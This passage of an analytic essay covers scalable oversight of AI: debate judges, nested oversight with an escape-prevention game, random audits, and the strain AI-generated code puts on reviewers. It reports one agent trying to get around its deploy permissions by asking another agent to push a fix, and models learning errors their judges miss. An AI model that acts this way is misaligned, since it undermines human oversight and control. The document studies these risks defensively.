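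Debate doesn't reliably help AI judges outside training either. In Carro's study, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance. *VeRA* (2026) used debate to assess 195 answers, and the number of wrong answers accepted fell from about 25 to 3. But the debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the single judge used one, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computing. In *SLMJury* (2026), debates among small models were less accurate than their best member alone. The best jury of three was barely more accurate than the best single judge (89.61% against 89.55%), because the strongest judges mostly made the same mistakes.

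### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

When the overseer is an AI, one question is how much weaker it can be than the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths play against each other in four games. The overseer had to judge a debate, find a hidden fault in a program, identify a secret killer in the party game Mafia, or stop an AI in a simulated company from escaping.

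The researchers rated players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the stronger side's rating in a particular game is 400 points higher, the weaker side wins about one time in eleven. A gap in general ability can produce a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. In debate, stronger models were better judges but not better at misleading the judge. In the programming game, extra ability helped the model hiding the fault more than the one looking for it.

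Engels and colleagues used these results to estimate the success rate of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated rate was 52% for debate, 14% for Mafia, 10% for the programming game and 9% for the simulated escape. The rates were lower for larger gaps.

Splitting oversight into more steps narrows the gap in ability at each step, but every step has to succeed. Suppose general ability helps both sides equally, and an overseer 500 points weaker in general ability is 300 points behind at the game. By the paper's formula, it succeeds 15% of the time in one step. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With three, the overall rate drops to 16%.

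No people judged these games, and the models are from early 2025 or before, so the percentages aren't forecasts for human oversight of current systems. The debate estimate also assumes that the two debaters compete, and it could be much too optimistic if they cooperated to deceive the judge.

### A person for every output or for an automatic judge

RLHF, recursive reward modelling and written principles use people to build an automatic judge, which then scores everything else. Critiques and debates need a person for each output if the judge is human. The formal debate papers intend human judging mainly for training. In use, the 2023 protocol accepts the first model's answer unless the second model objects, and no person takes part.

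Suppose a developer wants to score 100,000 outputs and a careful human judgement takes ten minutes. Judging every output would take about 16,700 hours. The developer could instead collect 10,000 judgements, in a tenth of the time, and use them to train an automatic judge. If people judge every output, a random slip affects one score, and in training data such slips may average out. But a mistake that most people make, such as trusting confident prose, becomes part of the automatic judge and affects how it scores all 100,000 outputs.

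A mixed design sends only doubtful cases to a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an automatic judge that decides the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. If it passes 10% of the outputs to people, they again spend about 1,700 hours. But if it is confidently wrong about 2% of the other 90,000, 1,800 errors never reach a person. The paper warns against letting any automatic judge decide alone where the consequences are serious.

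Human labels can also correct an automatic judge's estimate of how often a model is right, without people having to check every output. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows when this reduces the number of human labels needed. If 10% of outputs are bad, people would have to check 900 of them to estimate that rate directly with a standard error of one percentage point. Using an automatic judge might reduce this to 300 if it agrees closely with people, or increase it to 1,200 if it agrees poorly.

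The labels also go out of date during training. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge never changed, but its verdicts became less reliable as the model learned what the judge would accept. Labels collected before training couldn't have revealed this. Developers need new human judgements of the current model's outputs, so even an automatic judge requires more human work the longer training continues.

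## How far the volunteer evidence applies to AI oversight

Unlike volunteer projects such as curl and Wikipedia, AI developers pay their reviewers and can control how much arrives for checking, because they decide how much a model produces. There is still an argument for learning from the volunteers.

1. AI makes plausible work much cheaper to produce, while people still need about as long to check it properly.
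2. When work arrives faster than people can check it, they fall behind, check less carefully or turn work away unread.
3. The faults they miss are mostly in work that looks right.
4. AI oversight also depends on people with limited time.
5. AI oversight will therefore fail in similar ways unless developers limit what people have to check or make it easier to check.

Most text and code is still slow to check, though software can verify formal proofs quickly. AI tools also help people check, but even when most of the mistakes a scanner reported in curl were real, the team had to decide which ones mattered.

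The evidence that easily generated answers overload reviewers is more mixed. Bad answers quickly swamped Stack Overflow, but submissions of Wikipedia drafts rose only moderately, and the typical arXiv paper had no lasting delay, at least up to mid-2026. The evidence may also overrepresent overload, because journalists and researchers pay more attention to communities in trouble than to those that cope.

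The best-supported claim is that people miss convincing faults, and some of the evidence comes from AI training itself. When Wen and colleagues trained small models on human approval, people accepted far more wrong answers than they had before the training. Developers therefore don't need to infer this problem from Wikipedia.

AI oversight relies on people's limited time, but it doesn't always involve a queue. If a person must approve every code change or every risky action by an AI agent, a backlog can build up as it does in a software project. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers choose how many answers people rate, and a reward model scores the rest. A shortage of time leads to fewer or hastier ratings, with no visible backlog. The volunteers' experience with queues therefore applies mainly to approving individual outputs, but their experience with convincing errors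 also applies to rating answers for training.

### What AI developers can do that volunteers can't

Stack Overflow couldn't stop people from generating answers elsewhere and pasting them in. An AI developer runs the model and can reduce its output when reviewers fall behind, although this control has gaps. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes an agent at the company that could investigate faults but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, the first agent asked a second agent, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate caught the request. Clinton concluded that agents need limits on what they can access and do, since instructions alone weren't enough.

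Developers can also record which model produced each output, what instructions it received and who approved it. This avoids disputes like Stack Overflow's over whether a chatbot wrote an answer. But these records don't add reviewer time. Korean Wikipedia labelled all the edits made with its AI tool and still fell behind on reviewing them.

Reviewers who work for a developer can practise on cases with known answers, and they have less reason than volunteers to quit when the work gets dull. A Wikipedia editor who teaches one newcomer to check sources has to teach the next one too, but a developer can retrain the model or change its instructions, which may remove a fault from all later outputs. Anthropic, for example, updates its coding instructions whenever an agent discovers a new type of bug.

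### Random audits

A developer can also check outputs at random, whether or not anything looks wrong. Suppose a fault occurs independently in one output in 1,000. The chance that *n* random checks catch at least one instance is 1 − 0.999^*n*, or about 95% for 3,000 checks. At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks take 500 hours, whether the model produces a million outputs or a billion. If they find nothing, the developer can be fairly confident that the fault occurs less than once in 1,000 outputs.

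Such an audit estimates how common a fault is, but it doesn't stop each bad output. A million outputs would contain about 1,000 instances of this fault, and the audit would find about three. The rest would still reach users unless the developer could use those three to find them.

Random checks are also weak against very rare faults. If a fault occurs once in a million outputs, 3,000 checks have only a 0.3% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would take about three million checks, or 500,000 hours at ten minutes each. Yet rare faults can do the most damage. Over a million outputs, a one-in-a-million fault that costs $10 million does about a thousand times as much damage as a one-in-1,000 fault that costs $10 each time, which adds up to about $10,000.

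These figures hold only if reviewers always recognise the fault when they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the chance of catching the one-in-1,000 fault falls from 95% to 78%, and they need 6,000 checks to get back to 95%. If they never notice it, a larger sample does not help.

Checking riskier outputs more often can help. Anthropic logs every automated approval of code, and people review what Clinton calls a "risk-weighted sample". Suppose one change in 1,000 is faulty, and all the faulty ones are among the 1% of changes that handle passwords. A tenth of those changes would be faulty, and checking 29 of them at random would give a 95% chance of finding a fault. But this works only if the developer knows which kinds of changes are more likely to be faulty. Clinton doesn't report how many approvals people re-check or how many turn out to be wrong.

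Anthropic's team also tries to slip malicious changes past new AI reviewers before trusting them. Planting faults is an easy way to measure how often a reviewer catches a known kind of problem, even a very rare one, but it can't show how the reviewer would handle a kind that nobody thought to plant.

### What makes AI oversight harder

A curl maintainer who receives a bad report usually knows the code better than the sender, but a strong model may know more about its subject than anyone available to check its work. Reviewers already seem to find AI work harder to follow. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, and some respondents may have been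 less confident simply because they had too much code to read.

One model's errors can also repeat across all its outputs. Strangers make many different mistakes, and different reviewers catch different ones. If a thousand copies of a model make the same mistake, it may get past every reviewer who tends to miss errors of that kind. Once someone spots it, though, the developer can search all the outputs for it, which is harder with a thousand unrelated mistakes.

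Using AI to check AI may not remove these blind spots. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that such checks can create false confidence, because the checker may overlook the same things as the writer. Clinton argues that Anthropic's review agents don't share blind spots, since each has a narrow task and works separately. But he gives no measurements, and agents built on the same model could still miss the same fault.

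Training can make the problem worse by selecting for errors that reviewers miss. A Wikipedia contributor may reword AI text until a detector stops flagging it, but each contributor has to work this out separately. Training adjusts a model to what its judges approve over many rounds, even if nobody intends it to deceive them. Retraining is therefore less of an advantage than it seems. After a developer retrains a model on the faults an audit caught, a second audit may find nothing, either because the faults are gone or because the model now makes ones that reviewers don't notice. Repeating the same checks can't show which is true, so the developer would need slower or different checks whose results it hadn't used in training.

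### Does paying reviewers solve the problem?

Companies pay people to review code, so their experience shows how much of the difficulty comes from relying on volunteers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares companies that adopted AI coding agents at different times. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents increased lines of code by 30% but had no statistically significant effect on finished work. A November update covers 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports these changes after firms adopted agents.

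| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Labour spent writing code | −23% |
| Labour spent reviewing code | +43% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Completed tasks | +14% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

These firms moved people from writing code to reviewing it, which volunteer projects can rarely do. Review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, but approval still took more than 50% longer. One reason may be that the code needed more repair. In the August data, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled from 13%, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary. Stricter rules may also have contributed. An engineer at one company told Chen and Stratton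 that the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-written code after such code caused outages.

Hiring can't quickly remove the delay either. About 83% of reviews came from people who already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it.

The firms don't seem to have let more bugs through. This is evidence that overloaded reviewers don't inevitably lower their standards, but it isn't conclusive. The study has no data on outages, and Woodruff suspects that firms which pay to analyse their engineering work are more disciplined than most.

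Reviewers' own accounts are less reassuring. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% found it easier. About 47% said they now more often gave a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said they did so less often. Only about 9% of those invited responded, and frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to respond. The answers could also be consistent with a stable number of bug reports, because reviewers may have skipped checks that rarely found anything, or the extra bugs may not have been found yet.

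AI review had not relieved the pressure at this company. Of the survey's respondents, 82% had used it, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. But respondents who used AI review found keeping up slightly harder than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues suspect that heavy workloads lead people to use AI, so the difference doesn't show that the tools slow anyone down.

Paid work also brings pressure that volunteers mostly escape. One interviewee said colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, and others worried that such numbers counted for more in performance reviews than careful checking.

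AI laboratories have the same difficulty. Anthropic's announcement of a code review product, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), reports that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. By the second quarter, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Fiona Fung, an engineering director at Anthropic, said in June that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as the main constraints, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly.

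At Anthropic, AI agents now review each code change, and people review only regulated or truly critical code. In a retrospective test, the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Claude's website. Those bugs had got past the company's earlier checks, so catching a third is a gain. But the test can't measure how many new bugs will get through as a result of fewer people reading the code.

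So pay buys more reviewer hours, and in ordinary companies it seems to have prevented an obvious fall in quality. But it hasn't let people keep up with AI output, even at a laboratory that can afford to hire. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* explains why a company might then release unchecked work. The company keeps the whole gain from moving faster, while its customers and others bear part of the harm if something goes wrong. The paper doesn't test this theoretical argument on actual companies.

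### Five requirements for oversight

The volunteers' difficulties suggest five recommendations for designers of oversight. Most of the evidence for these recommendations comes from outside AI training, so it is largely an inference that they apply to it.

Developers should measure how long checking takes. The Wikimedia Foundation's counts left out reviewers' hours, so they couldn't show whether longer checks explained the complaints of a flood. Chen and Stratton's study shows that companies can get a rough measure from records they already keep. But managers might turn this measure into a target. Woodruff points out that time to approval falls both when people review more efficiently and when they stop reading. Developers would therefore also need to re-check a random sample of approved work. No one has tested whether measuring checking time improves oversight.

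Generation should slow down when the review backlog grows. The curl project couldn't slow the people and tools sending it reports, so it closed its reporting form for a month, which relieved the team for a while. This partly tests whether stopping new reports helps, but it doesn't test a laboratory limiting its own model. A laboratory could cap the unreviewed work of each team or agent, as GitHub lets projects do with open pull requests.

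Such a cap gives people a reason to approve work unread, because that is the quickest way to make room for more. It would also mean giving up a lot of output. In Woodruff, Chen and Stratton's simulations, software output rises 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but 341% if it speeds up as much as coding. A company that expected anything similar would be reluctant to slow down while its competitors didn't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes making companies liable for the harm their unchecked systems cause, which would reduce the advantage of skipping review.

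The producer should supply evidence that is easy to check. Wiki Education, whose staff spent a month checking sources, now asks contributors to quote the passage behind each claim. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, respondents most often chose having authors review their own work before submitting it as one of their two most helpful strategies. This finding reflects opinion, since the researchers didn't compare teams with and without that practice. Anthropic requires its review agents to prove that each fault they report is real. As its confidence in the findings grew, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but Clinton doesn't say how many of the comments were right.

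A capable model can also fake evidence, like the invented screenshots sent to open-source mentors, or select only the evidence that supports its case, and training could make it better at both. A person or program therefore has to be able to confirm the evidence independently, as with an exact quotation or a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Even then, reviewers who strictly require evidence will reject some good work whose value is hard to demonstrate.

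Developers should plan for the work of handling correct findings as well as false ones. At curl, the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities recovered in 2026, but the team then had several times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Anthropic reports that one of its models found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software in a few weeks, and that patching them became the bottleneck. This is good evidence of the problem in security work, but applying it to faults in AI models is an inference. A monitoring system that got better at finding real faults in a model could likewise create more work for the developer, who would need to investigate and repair each one.

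AI may do much of the repair. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors at Anthropic, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. If such fixes are reliable, each correct finding makes much less work for people. But someone still has to check the fixes, since a patch can introduce a vulnerability, as one suggested for curl would have. Fixing a fault in a model's behaviour may also require new training and then new tests, because training can change behaviour that nobody meant to alter.

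Finally, developers should protect the training of new reviewers. Beginners now find fewer easy tasks to learn from at Stack Overflow and in some open-source projects. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% of respondents agreed that their review conversations now felt less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like "just a pass through" to the author's language model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that automating junior work will shrink the future supply of people able to check AI. Experienced people may speed up this decline by recording their judgements as training data for the systems that replace them.

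By the time a shortage of reviewers appears, though, AI may be good enough to do the reviewing, and then the money spent on training people would be wasted. AI could also train people faster than routine work did, for example by generating practice cases, which *Some Simple Economics of AGI* itself recommends. Neither has been demonstrated, and a developer that stops training reviewers now can't quickly replace them if AI reviewers turn out to miss the same errors as the models they check. A laboratory could set aside some real cases for beginners to judge before they see an expert's verdict. This would take up experts' time now, while any benefit would come years later, and no study has measured whether it produces better reviewers.
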